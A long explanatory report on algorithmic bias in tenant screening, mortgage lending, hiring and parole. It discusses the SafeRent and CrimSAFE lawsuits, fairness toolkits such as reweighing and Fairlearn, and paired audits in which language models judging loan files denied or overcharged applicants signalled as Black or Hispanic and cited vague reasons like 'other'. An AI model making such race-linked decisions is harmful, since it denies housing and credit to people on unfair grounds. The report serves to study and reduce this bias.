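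A landlord sends an applicant's details to a screening company, which looks up records and returns a score, a recommendation or both. A well-documented example is the SafeRent Score, a product of SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, describes how the score works according to tenants who sued the company. It combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and past eviction cases, weighted by how well they predict "lease performance". Scores range from 200 to 800, and higher is better. The report is marked accept, decline or conditional based on a minimum score the landlord has already chosen. Landlords can't change the formula and don't know its weights.

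Credit history differs greatly by race. The lawsuit cited these figures for American consumers in October 2021:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median credit score | 612 | 661 | 725 |
| Share with a subprime score | 45.1% | 31.5% | 18.3% |

A landlord who rejected everyone with a subprime score would accept 55 percent of the Black consumers and 82 percent of the white ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. For Hispanic consumers the ratio would be 0.84. SafeRent's formula is more complex, but any rule that relies heavily on credit scores will tend to accept Black and Hispanic applicants at lower rates than white applicants.

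Debt records partly measure wealth. A family may end up with an overdue account because it has no savings to pay for a car repair. According to the lawsuit, Black families in 2017 owned less than seven cents for every dollar of wealth that white families owned. Overdue accounts of this kind may be a poor predictor of whether someone pays the rent.

Eviction records are a further problem because a landlord can create one just by filing a case. *Racial and Gender Disparities among Evicted Americans* (Hepburn, Louis and Desmond, 2020) studied millions of court records from 39 states and found that landlords filed a disproportionate share of cases against Black renters.

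Tenant-screening reports sometimes include another person's records. Even ProPublica's reporters got nearly 4 percent of the matches wrong in their COMPAS analysis. Suppose two groups each have 50 applicants with an eviction record and 1,000 without one. If sloppy matching attaches a stranger's record to 1 percent of the applicants without one in the first group and 3 percent in the second, 10 of the 60 records found in the first group are wrong, and 30 of the 80 in the second. Mismatches are more likely among people who share a surname with many others, which is more common among Hispanic Americans than among non-Hispanic white Americans. How often screening companies make this mistake, and for whom, does not seem to be public.

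### Louis v. SafeRent

In spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman, applied for an apartment in a Massachusetts complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. She had a housing voucher, so the local housing agency would pay part of her rent directly to the landlord. Metropolitan turned her down because her SafeRent tenant-screening score was too low. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) reports that she sent references from two landlords to show she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. The apartment she eventually found cost $200 a month more and was in an area with more crime.

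Monica Douglas, also a Black woman with a voucher, applied elsewhere. The management company rejected her over her credit history and a landlord-tenant court record that SafeRent had reported, then accepted her after a housing advocacy group helped her appeal.

The two women and a local charity that helps people find housing sued in May 2022. They alleged that the score ignored vouchers and that its reliance on credit history gave Black and Hispanic applicants lower scores. Vouchers pay on average over 73 percent of the rent, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented the plaintiffs. On a $1,500 apartment, the housing agency would pay about $1,095 and the tenant $405. A score that ignores the voucher has omitted variable bias, because it treats this tenant like someone with the same credit record who must pay the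 whole $1,500.

SafeRent answered that landlords make the decisions, that credit history was only one element of the score, and that the lawsuit contained no data on who had got housing. Metropolitan added that national credit figures were not evidence about applicants to its buildings. Both companies were right about the gap in the evidence, but a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume that the alleged facts are true and ask only whether they make a plausible claim.

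On 26 July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent proceed and dismissed the consumer-protection claims. She reasoned that if a low credit score makes rejection more likely, and Black and Hispanic people more often have low scores, they would be rejected more often. She did not fault the plaintiffs for failing to state the model's weights, because SafeRent kept them secret. She left open whether credit history or some other input caused any disparity.

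The parties settled before any court decided whether SafeRent's scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024) bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence of an admission of liability. SafeRent told the Associated Press that it still believed its scores were lawful but that litigation was slow and expensive. Judge Kelley gave the settlement final approval on 20 November 2024.

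Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, up to $1.1 million was for the lawyers. The other $1.175 million covered payments to rejected voucher holders in Massachusetts, the cost of running the settlement, and awards of up to $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas. SafeRent also accepted limits on its product for five years, starting within a year of signing:

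- It may not give a score, or an accept or decline recommendation based on one, to landlords who use its "affordable" model.
- Landlords who use its other models must certify that the applicant has no voucher. Otherwise they get the underlying records without a score.
- It may use a new score for voucher holders only if an outside body, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, has found it valid for them.

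These limits address the complaint about vouchers much better than the complaint about race. A Black applicant without a voucher gets the same kind of score as before. The limits also still allow SafeRent to pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, even for voucher holders, and credit scores are the input with the documented racial gap. The payments went only to people in Massachusetts, but the limits as written are not confined to that state.

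The statistics in the case describe credit scores among the general public. Nobody has published SafeRent Scores or rejection rates by race, so the size of any racial gap in them is unknown. The national figures could overstate that gap for the people in the settlement, because part of the national gap in credit scores reflects income, and everyone in the settlement held a voucher and so had a low income.

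The score's predictive value is also unsettled. In Greater Boston Legal Services' *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action* (2024), a lawyer for the tenants said there was no evidence that credit scores predict ability to pay rent. SafeRent's description of how it weights its inputs implies that they do, but neither side published a test.

### The CrimSAFE case

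The second lawsuit, against the same company under its earlier name, did go to trial. It concerned CrimSAFE, which searches criminal records using a filter rather than a learned score. The landlord decides which offences count, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how far back to look (up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges).

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had a brain injury from an accident, could live with her. The screening software CrimSAFE reported a record for Mikhail, and the building's manager, WinnResidential, turned him down. WinnResidential had set the software to hide the details of records from on-site staff, so they couldn't see that this one was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was later withdrawn. Mikhail was not allowed to move in until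 June 2017, after his mother had filed a discrimination complaint.

Arroyo and a fair housing centre claimed that such screening has a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. A federal judge ruled for CoreLogic on this claim in July 2023, after a ten-day trial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result on 20 February 2026 in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*. It held that housing law can apply to screening companies, but that CoreLogic had not caused the rejection, because WinnResidential chose the settings and made the decision. The court also held that the housing centre had no standing to sue, and it reversed a small award to the Arroyos over access to Mikhail's file. No further appeal seems to have followed.

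The appeal court did not decide whether criminal-record screening burdens Hispanic or Black applicants unfairly, so the outcome is not evidence that CrimSAFE is unbiased. The court's reasoning may also not apply to a product like the SafeRent Score, whose formula landlords cannot see or change.

### The dispute over mortgage denials

In 2023, lenders denied 16.6 percent of Black applicants for standard home-purchase mortgages, 12.0 percent of Hispanic white applicants and 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to federal data cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The raw gap is well documented, but how much of it reflects differences in finances is disputed.

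In August 2021 The Markup published an analysis of more than two million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, which the government does not insure. Its reporters, Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner, held 17 factors constant, including income and debt. Compared with similar white applicants, Black applicants were still 80 percent more likely to be denied, and Latino applicants 40 percent more likely. Trade groups for banks and mortgage lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores and government-backed loans. The Markup answered that the government removes credit scores from the data it makes public.

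The objection about credit scores is serious because they differ so much by race. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential data that included credit scores. They found that applicants' measurable risk explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. Risk factors missing from their data accounted for at least some of that remainder. Relative to the 2023 white denial rate, a gap of 1 to 2 points would make a denial roughly 17 to 34 percent more likely. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but this increase is far below The Markup's 80 percent.

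That does not rule out bias in the software, because Bhutta and colleagues asked whether lenders treat applicants with the same finances differently, which is closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact. They also found that the automated underwriting systems many lenders use, which do not take race into account, approve minority applicants less often. Their method counts that difference as explained if it comes from credit scores and debt. Someone who thinks credit scores reflect past discrimination will not accept that as a full explanation.

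The Markup's data recorded lenders' final decisions, which both software and staff influence, although its headline blamed "mortgage-approval algorithms". *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* compared software and staff more directly. It found gaps in access to loans between minority borrowers and otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. The software may not have caused these differences, since lenders may use it for different kinds of loan.

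### Prices, and models that predict better

Algorithmic lenders could also charge Black and Hispanic borrowers more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee against default. The fee for the guarantee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers who match on both should pose the same credit risk to the lender, so it has little reason to charge them different rates. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates on these loans and on government-insured ones, which cost them an estimated $450 million or more a year. Online "fintech" lenders, which set rates without a loan officer, had gaps about as large as other lenders' on the guaranteed loans and smaller ones on the insured loans.

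Interest rates are only part of the price of a mortgage, because a borrower can pay more upfront for a lower rate. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses newer data, finds that racial gaps in cost are nearly zero overall.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used records of about nine million American mortgages to compare default predictions from a traditional statistical model with those from machine learning, which can pick up more complicated patterns. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to the more accurate machine-learning model. In a simulated loan market, the switch widened the differences in interest rates between groups and within them.

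The researchers considered two explanations. The new model might work out borrowers' race from other inputs, or it might simply fit the relation between finances and default more closely. They attributed most of the effect to the second. Suppose a simple model gives 800 white and 200 Black borrowers the same 5 percent risk of default. A more flexible one separates them into people with a 3 percent risk and people with an 8 percent risk:

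| | White borrowers | Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls to 3% | 520 (65%) | 80 (40%) |
| Risk rises to 8% | 280 (35%) | 120 (60%) |
| Average risk, old model | 5% | 5% |
| Average risk, new model | 4.75% | 6% |

Most white borrowers gain from the new predictions and most Black borrowers lose, even though race was not an input and the predictions may be more accurate for everyone. People disagree about whether that is unfair for the same reasons they disagree about release scores. The study simulated the change, so it doesn't show what lenders who adopted such models did.

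### Language models that judge loan files

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran a paired audit like those for résumés. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining three credit scores (640, 715 and 790) with the applicant's race given as Black or white. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments they did not state the applicant's race but signalled it by a name or by a city with many or few Black residents. The table shows how much worse the model treated the Black version.

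| Signal of race | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City | 0.3 points lower* | 0.06 points higher |

*Not statistically significant.

The first row is the least realistic, because lenders are not allowed to use race in the decision. The effect of a name is much smaller, and the effect of a city may partly reflect its housing market. With race stated, the approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. Hispanic applicants faced about half the penalty that Black applicants did. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns.

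Bowen and colleagues then added one instruction, "You should use no bias in making this decision". The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points.

The researchers also argue that the model's penalty makes no commercial sense, since Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of 1,000 loans fell behind on payments at similar rates. That evidence is weak because the estimated difference was about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A stronger result from the same sample is that, among borrowers with similar finances, the model charged Black borrowers 0.43 percentage points more when it was given their race, while its interest rates differed little by race when it wasn't.

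*Hidden in the Reasons*, posted in November 2026, is a newer test that uses a different signal, the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and paired each with a copy that kept the applicant's finances the same but moved the home to a mostly white area of similar income in the same metropolitan region. Four small open models judged every version under an ordinary prompt and three anti-bias prompts. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, for the ordinary prompt and two of the others.

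| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near zero | 1.8 |

A positive gap means more denials in minority areas. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1 denied 54.7 percent of applications but 34.0 percent of the copies. The third anti-bias prompt, which asked for fair decisions under lending law, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. No prompt helped all four models, so the single sentence that worked for Bowen and colleagues may not work for other models or other signals of race.

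The models also gave different reasons when they denied both versions. Llama-3.1 cited the collateral in 39.7 percent of denials in Hispanic areas of New York and 25.4 percent of the matching denials in white areas, though the loan was the same share of the home's value. Llama-Open-Finance cited credit history more often in minority areas, although the file contained no credit information. Mistral's decisions hardly differed, so an audit that counted only approvals would have passed it. But it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3 percent of its denials in those Hispanic areas and 7.7 percent of the matching ones, and that reason gives applicants nothing to correct or dispute.

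Several features of the test may have enlarged the gaps. Every file stated the area's minority share as a percentage, which a lender could leave out. The files lacked credit scores, so the models had less other information to use. Real lenders had denied all the applications, so the sample contains no clearly strong ones. The researchers didn't use the chat format each model was trained on, which could have made the instructions against bias less effective. All four models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and no comparable mortgage audit of those larger models seems to have been published. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to hand underwriting directly to an off-the-shelf language model.

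### Gender

Much less is known about gender in housing decisions. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in how GPT-4 Turbo judged loan files for men and women, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test for one. Louis and Douglas, both women, did not claim sex discrimination in their lawsuit. Ali and colleagues found little skew by gender in who saw housing advertisements on Facebook.

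Eviction records are the most likely source of a racial gap in tenant-screening scores. Hepburn and colleagues found that Black and Latina women faced higher eviction rates than Black and Latino men, so a score that counts evictions could disadvantage these women by both race and sex. Testing this would require scores broken down by race and sex together, which no screening company seems to have published.

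## Do people correct a biased score, and are they fairer without one?

Landlords, recruiters and judges made these decisions long before they had scores to use. A biased model could still be an improvement on the people it advises or replaces, and the people who use it might correct its mistakes. Most of the evidence on both points comes from hiring and criminal justice.

### Employers and parole boards

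*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, reports the largest test of American employers. The researchers sent more than 83,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one and a distinctively white name on the other. Employers contacted 24 percent of applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, so employers contacted roughly 23 percent of applicants with Black names and 25 percent of those with white names, an impact ratio of about 0.92. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but only because companies that favoured men offset companies that favoured women.

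In the yes-or-no audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had almost the same racial gap, while most newer models slightly favoured Black names. On names alone, recent language models look no worse than large employers and may be better. The comparison is rough, because a model answering a prompt is not a whole hiring process. The employers' figure may also partly reflect screening software, which some of these companies probably used. But Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website, so screening software is unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

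For parole, *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021) used more than 700 transcripts of California hearings for people serving life sentences. Commissioners granted parole to Black candidates less often than to white ones, and differences in the candidates' efforts at rehabilitation did not explain the gap. A significant part of it came from the commissioners' reliance on psychological assessments, judgments of behaviour and prosecutors' recommendations. So even without a risk score, the assessments and recommendations a board relies on can bias its decisions.

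### A model against New York's parole board

*An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) estimated how much better a parole board could do if it released people based on predicted risk. The study covered Black, Hispanic and white men who had parole hearings in New York from 2012 to 2015. The board granted parole in about 20 percent of hearings. The rates calculated from the published counts were 22 percent for white men, 19 percent for Hispanic men and 18 percent for Black men.

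Their model used 91 facts about each man, including his age, arrest history, sentence and race, to predict an arrest within three years of release. They trained it on the 4,168 men who left prison on parole, using Super Learner, which combines several prediction techniques. Super Learner repeatedly holds back a tenth of the records, tests each technique on that tenth, and gives more weight to the techniques that predict best. The model had an AUC of 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest, about as good as PATTERN.

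The men the board released and the men it turned down had very similar predicted risks, so the board was barely sorting them by risk. Among those released, about 1 percent of men convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent crime, compared with almost 12 percent of men convicted of third-degree burglary. This suggests that the board held the men convicted of murder to a stricter standard, perhaps to punish them further or to avoid a scandal. New York law lets the board consider factors other than risk, so the study partly measures a disagreement about goals.

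The hardest problem for such a comparison is selective labels, meaning that researchers see outcomes only for people the board released. Suppose 100 men have identical files. The board releases 20 of them, and police later arrest four. A model trained on those 20 will give all 100 a risk of 20 percent. But if the board turned down some of the others because they made threats at the hearing, those men's true risk may be 40 percent, and researchers could not tell this from the data.

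Laqueur and Copus checked for this in three ways:

| Group | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,642 men denied parole who soon had a second hearing | 20% granted parole | 24% granted parole |
| 6,784 men denied parole who left when their sentences expired | 9% with a violent arrest in three years | 11.7% |
| 1,998 men paroled in 2017 | 15% with any arrest in one year | 17.6% |

If the board had turned men down for parole for reasons missing from the records, it should have paroled fewer of them than predicted at their second hearings. It paroled slightly more, though the hearings were usually two years apart and the men may have changed. A more direct test is to compare predicted and actual arrests among the men who served their full sentences. The model predicted their overall arrest rate accurately, but their rate of violent arrest was 30 percent higher than predicted.

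The 2017 group is useful because it probably includes many men whom the earlier board would have kept in prison. After bad publicity and several new appointments, the board had raised its release rate to 31 percent. If the additional men released, about 35 percent of the group, account for the whole prediction error, their arrest rate was about 50 percent higher than predicted. For violent arrests, the prediction matched the outcome.

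To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus repeated their calculations on the assumption that the men denied parole were up to twice as risky as predicted. For 2015, they estimated:

| | Actual | If the predictions are right | If the true risk is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest release rate without more arrests | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest, with the same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, with the same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |

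They also estimated that the board could have released equal shares of each racial group while releasing almost as many people in total. But they imposed this equality as a condition, and the model did not produce it on its own. If predicted risk differs between groups, equal release rates would require a different cut-off for each race, which would raise the legal problem of disparate treatment.

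These results come from a simulation, and Laqueur and Copus say they are not recommending the model for actual parole decisions. Much of the possible gain may be achievable without a model. They estimate that releasing everyone would have raised the three-year arrest rate only from 31 to 35 percent, and the violent arrest rate from 6.9 to 8 percent.

New York's parole board already had a risk score, COMPAS, which it adopted after a 2011 change in the law. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group, later read 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in denial and found that most of the people denied had low-risk scores. A better prediction would not have helped them if the board was willing to disregard it.

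### When scores reach the people who decide

*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) found that Pennsylvania's parole board made some use of its forecasts. In the second half of 2012, the board began to receive forecasts of whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a nonviolent crime or not arrested. Some forecasts weren't ready in time, so Berk could compare hearings with and without them. At prisoners' first hearings, the board paroled 58 percent when it had a forecast and 62 percent when it didn't. Part of that difference may be because staff gave priority to forecasts for prisoners with violent convictions, whom the board paroled less often anyway.

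The forecasts may have changed which prisoners were paroled more than how many. Among prisoners whose current offence was not violent but for whom the model made a highly reliable forecast of a violent arrest, the board paroled 54 percent without the forecast and 39 percent with it. After the board began receiving forecasts, the odds relative to no arrest fell by 19 percent for a nonviolent arrest on parole and by 34 percent for a violent one. Using Berk's starting figures, this means the share of parolees with a nonviolent arrest fell from about 31 to 27 percent, and the share with a violent arrest fell from about 3.3 to 2.3 percent.

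This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the second comparison sets earlier releases against later ones, and other things may also have changed. Berk notes that the discussions about the forecasts may themselves have made board members look more carefully at each case. The results also combine all racial groups, so they do not show whether the forecasts made parole fairer.

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk people with nonviolent convictions out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified as low risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges therefore responded to the score, but they diverted fewer than half of the people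 the guidelines recommended for diversion. Sentences also rose for people with higher scores, so overall incarceration did not fall. Neither the 2019 paper nor its published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found a detectable gain in public safety.

Judges often overrode the score in favor of young defendants, treating their youth as a reason for leniency. These defendants had high scores because age is a strong predictor of reoffending. Using the score raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score.

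Judges did not correct for race in the same way. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. In the courts that used the score most, the disparities grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. The researchers' simulations suggest that the racial gap could have widened slightly if judges had always followed the score.

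Another study examined over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. It found that a low-risk recommendation made defendants 16 percent more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). This is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's result, because people rated low risk can benefit while others receive longer sentences. The university also reports that racial bias persisted.

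In Kentucky, a racial gap widened among people with identical scores. Judges there already received a risk level for each defendant, and in June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions not to require money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. After accounting for this, Albright (2025) estimated that the recommendation alone increased these decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off. Judges probably followed the recommendation because they would take less of the blame if the defendant committed a crime.

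Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to it. In an invented example, one judge has 80 white defendants and 20 Black ones, and the recommendation raises that judge's rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points. Another has 20 white defendants and 80 Black ones, and the rate rises by 5 points. Each judge treats both races alike, yet lenient bail rises by 17 points for white defendants and 8 for Black ones, a gap that an audit of the score alone would miss.

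People who screen résumés may depart from recommendations less often than judges do, perhaps because judges have firm views about punishment and answer publicly for their decisions. In an experiment by Kyra Wilson and other researchers, summarised by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 528 people assessed candidates with the help of simulated language models that favoured some racial groups. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. That figure is a maximum, and the researchers built in the bias deliberately, so it does not show how often real hiring tools mislead recruiters. But it is a good reason to doubt that a human reviewer will reliably catch a biased recommendation.

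Language models have not yet had a comparable test in parole. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study focused on Israel, gave 150 cases to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Their recommendations matched the human decisions 56 to 68 percent of the time and leaned towards rehabilitation. Agreement is a poor measure of quality, because a model that always agreed with New York's board would also give too little weight to risk. The pilot's abstract gives no results by race or gender.

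### Is a shared error worse than many separate ones?

Defenders of models argue that a model's bias is at least easier to find than an employer's. A tester can put thousands of paired résumés through a language model. Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 applications to 108 companies and could still identify with high confidence only 23 that discriminated against Black applicants.

Parole decisions can be even harder to examine. *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued California's corrections department, accusing it of blocking access to records that researchers wanted to check for racial bias. The researchers hoped to build a machine-learning tool that would flag inconsistent decisions for review. Such a tool could help expose human bias without deciding who is released.

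Finding a model's bias does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. The federal government has repeatedly measured PATTERN's over-prediction for Black prisoners and has not removed it. Many commercial makers keep their formulas and results private, which makes bias harder for outsiders to find. Changing Kentucky's formula would not by itself stop judges from applying the same recommendation unevenly.

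Critics of models argue that a shared model repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used. If ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of qualified applicants, independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and data, all ten reject the same fifth. The repeated rejections at pymetrics suggest that real employers fall somewhere between these extremes.

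Human discrimination in hiring also varies between companies, so applicants have some chance of avoiding it. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the employer contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. A worker turned away by one of these companies might do better elsewhere, but not if the other companies use the same biased model.

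Uniform treatment has benefits too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, language models gave more consistent sentences than 123 retired judges in two fictional cases. That consistency would make sentences depend less on which judge a defendant gets, though a consistent model can also be consistently biased. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that replied to applicants from a few central phone numbers. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a common procedure can restrain individual prejudice.

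The argument that scale makes a biased score more harmful is strongest where people can't go elsewhere and nobody may overrule the score, as with Louisiana's automatic bar on parole. It is weaker where an outside body can test the model and require changes, because correcting one formula can help everyone it rates, while reforming hiring at 108 companies would take 108 separate efforts.

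## What other remedies have large technology firms built, and how well do they work?

Developers can try to correct a biased model by changing the data it learns from, the way it learns, or what happens to its output. Meta's Variance Reduction System takes the third approach, adjusting bids after a model has predicted who will respond to an advertisement. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses the same three categories, as does *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced IBM's free toolkit of the same name. The toolkit's first version had nine methods for reducing bias and more than 71 measures for detecting it.

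### Changing the data

One of IBM's methods, reweighing, leaves every past record as it is but makes some records count for more than others in training. Each record gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top line is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated. The bottom line is how common it really is. Take the invented company whose managers hired 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women:

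| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 400 | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 300 |
| Men, not hired | 600 | 35% | 30% | 1.17 | 700 |
| Women, hired | 200 | 15% | 10% | 1.50 | 300 |
| Women, not hired | 800 | 35% | 40% | 0.875 | 700 |

In the weighted records, the company hired 30 percent of each gender. Playing football also no longer predicts who was hired. Before weighting, 36 percent of footballers and 24 percent of other applicants got a job, and after weighting both figures are 30 percent. The weighted records therefore provide no basis for a model to favor footballers, even though they still include hobbies.

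The weighting works this well only because football was related to hiring through gender alone. If the managers had also preferred footballers to other applicants of the same gender, a model trained on the weighted records would still favour footballers and therefore select more men.

Bellamy and colleagues tested the toolkit's methods on 45,222 census records labelled by income, 1,000 German credit records and 6,167 records from ProPublica's COMPAS data. They repeated each test on 25 random splits. On the census data, reweighing made outcomes more equal with little loss of accuracy. The COMPAS results were more mixed, though reweighing was still among the better methods. Results for the small German dataset varied a lot from split to split. IBM was testing its own software in these experiments, and the public datasets it used were old. Five years later, *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting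 Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023) still found that nobody seemed to have evaluated reweighing thoroughly.

### Changing the training

Fairlearn, a toolkit that grew out of a project at Microsoft Research, lets a developer put a limit on the gap between groups and then looks for the most accurate model within that limit. The method comes from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. For selection rates, the problem is:

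minimise the error rate, subject to |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ ε for every group

With ε set at 0.02, each group's selection rate must be within 2 percentage points of the overall rate. The developer can limit gaps in false positive and false negative rates instead. The software then works in rounds:

1. It trains an ordinary model and measures each group's selection rate.
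2. If the model selects too many men, the software adds a cost to every "yes" for a man in the training data and subtracts one from every "yes" for a woman.
3. It trains a new model on the changed costs and measures again.
4. It keeps adjusting the costs, putting the most weight on the limits the models have exceeded most, until more rounds would hardly help.
5. The final product is a mixture of the models from all the rounds. For each new applicant, the software picks one of them at random.

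The penalties for a model's answers determine its cut-off for predicting yes. In an ordinary model, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it predicts yes for anyone whose chance of a positive label is above 50 percent. If the software adds an amount *d* to the penalty for a yes, the cut-off becomes (1 + *d*)/2. If *d* is 0.2 for men and −0.2 for women, a model given gender as an input would use a cut-off of 60 percent for men and 40 percent for women.

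A model that is given only applicants' hobbies has to use the average *d* for each group. If 80 percent of footballers are men, the average *d* for footballers is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, and their cut-off is 56 percent. If 80 percent of the other applicants are women, their cut-off is 44 percent. The developer therefore needs to know gender during training but not when scoring applicants. In effect, the model reverses the proxy so that it favours women, but it does so crudely, because women who play football face the higher cut-off and men who don't play get the lower one.

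The random choice in the last step may also be hard to defend to an applicant, since two people with identical applications can get different answers. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues offer a simpler search that produces a single fixed model. That model did about as well on new data in their tests, but the search becomes impractical with more than a few groups.

They compared their main method with others on four datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS data and a record of who passed the American bar exam. Nearly all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on Dutch census data, where errors rose more. Reweighing often left a substantial gap. The main method generally did as well as the others or better. But to make the comparison even, the researchers gave every model race or gender as an input, so this test doesn't show how well the method works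 when the trait isn't an input.

The method also can't enforce some kinds of fairness, including equal positive predictive value and calibration, so it could not have held COMPAS to the standard that COMPAS's makers preferred. It was built for yes-or-no predictions and usually enforces one definition of fairness at a time, according to *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), which tries to extend it.

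*Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (Misherghi and Greenspan, 2020) announced Google's MinDiff, which follows a similar idea. It adds a penalty during training when a model's predictions differ between two groups. A companion method, Counterfactual Logit Pairing, builds the test used in paired-résumé audits into training by penalising a model if its prediction changes when only a reference to the sensitive trait changes.

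### Changing the output

The most direct remedy is to keep the model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. In tests by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, adjusting the output for each group left no statistically detectable disparity, but it sometimes produced more errors than their own method.

IBM's toolkit includes a method that changes only decisions on scores near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50 and the developer chooses a band from 45 to 55, everyone in the disadvantaged group who scores within the band gets a yes and everyone else in the band gets a no. On the census data, this made outcomes much more equal but significantly reduced accuracy, and Bellamy and colleagues call the method brittle.

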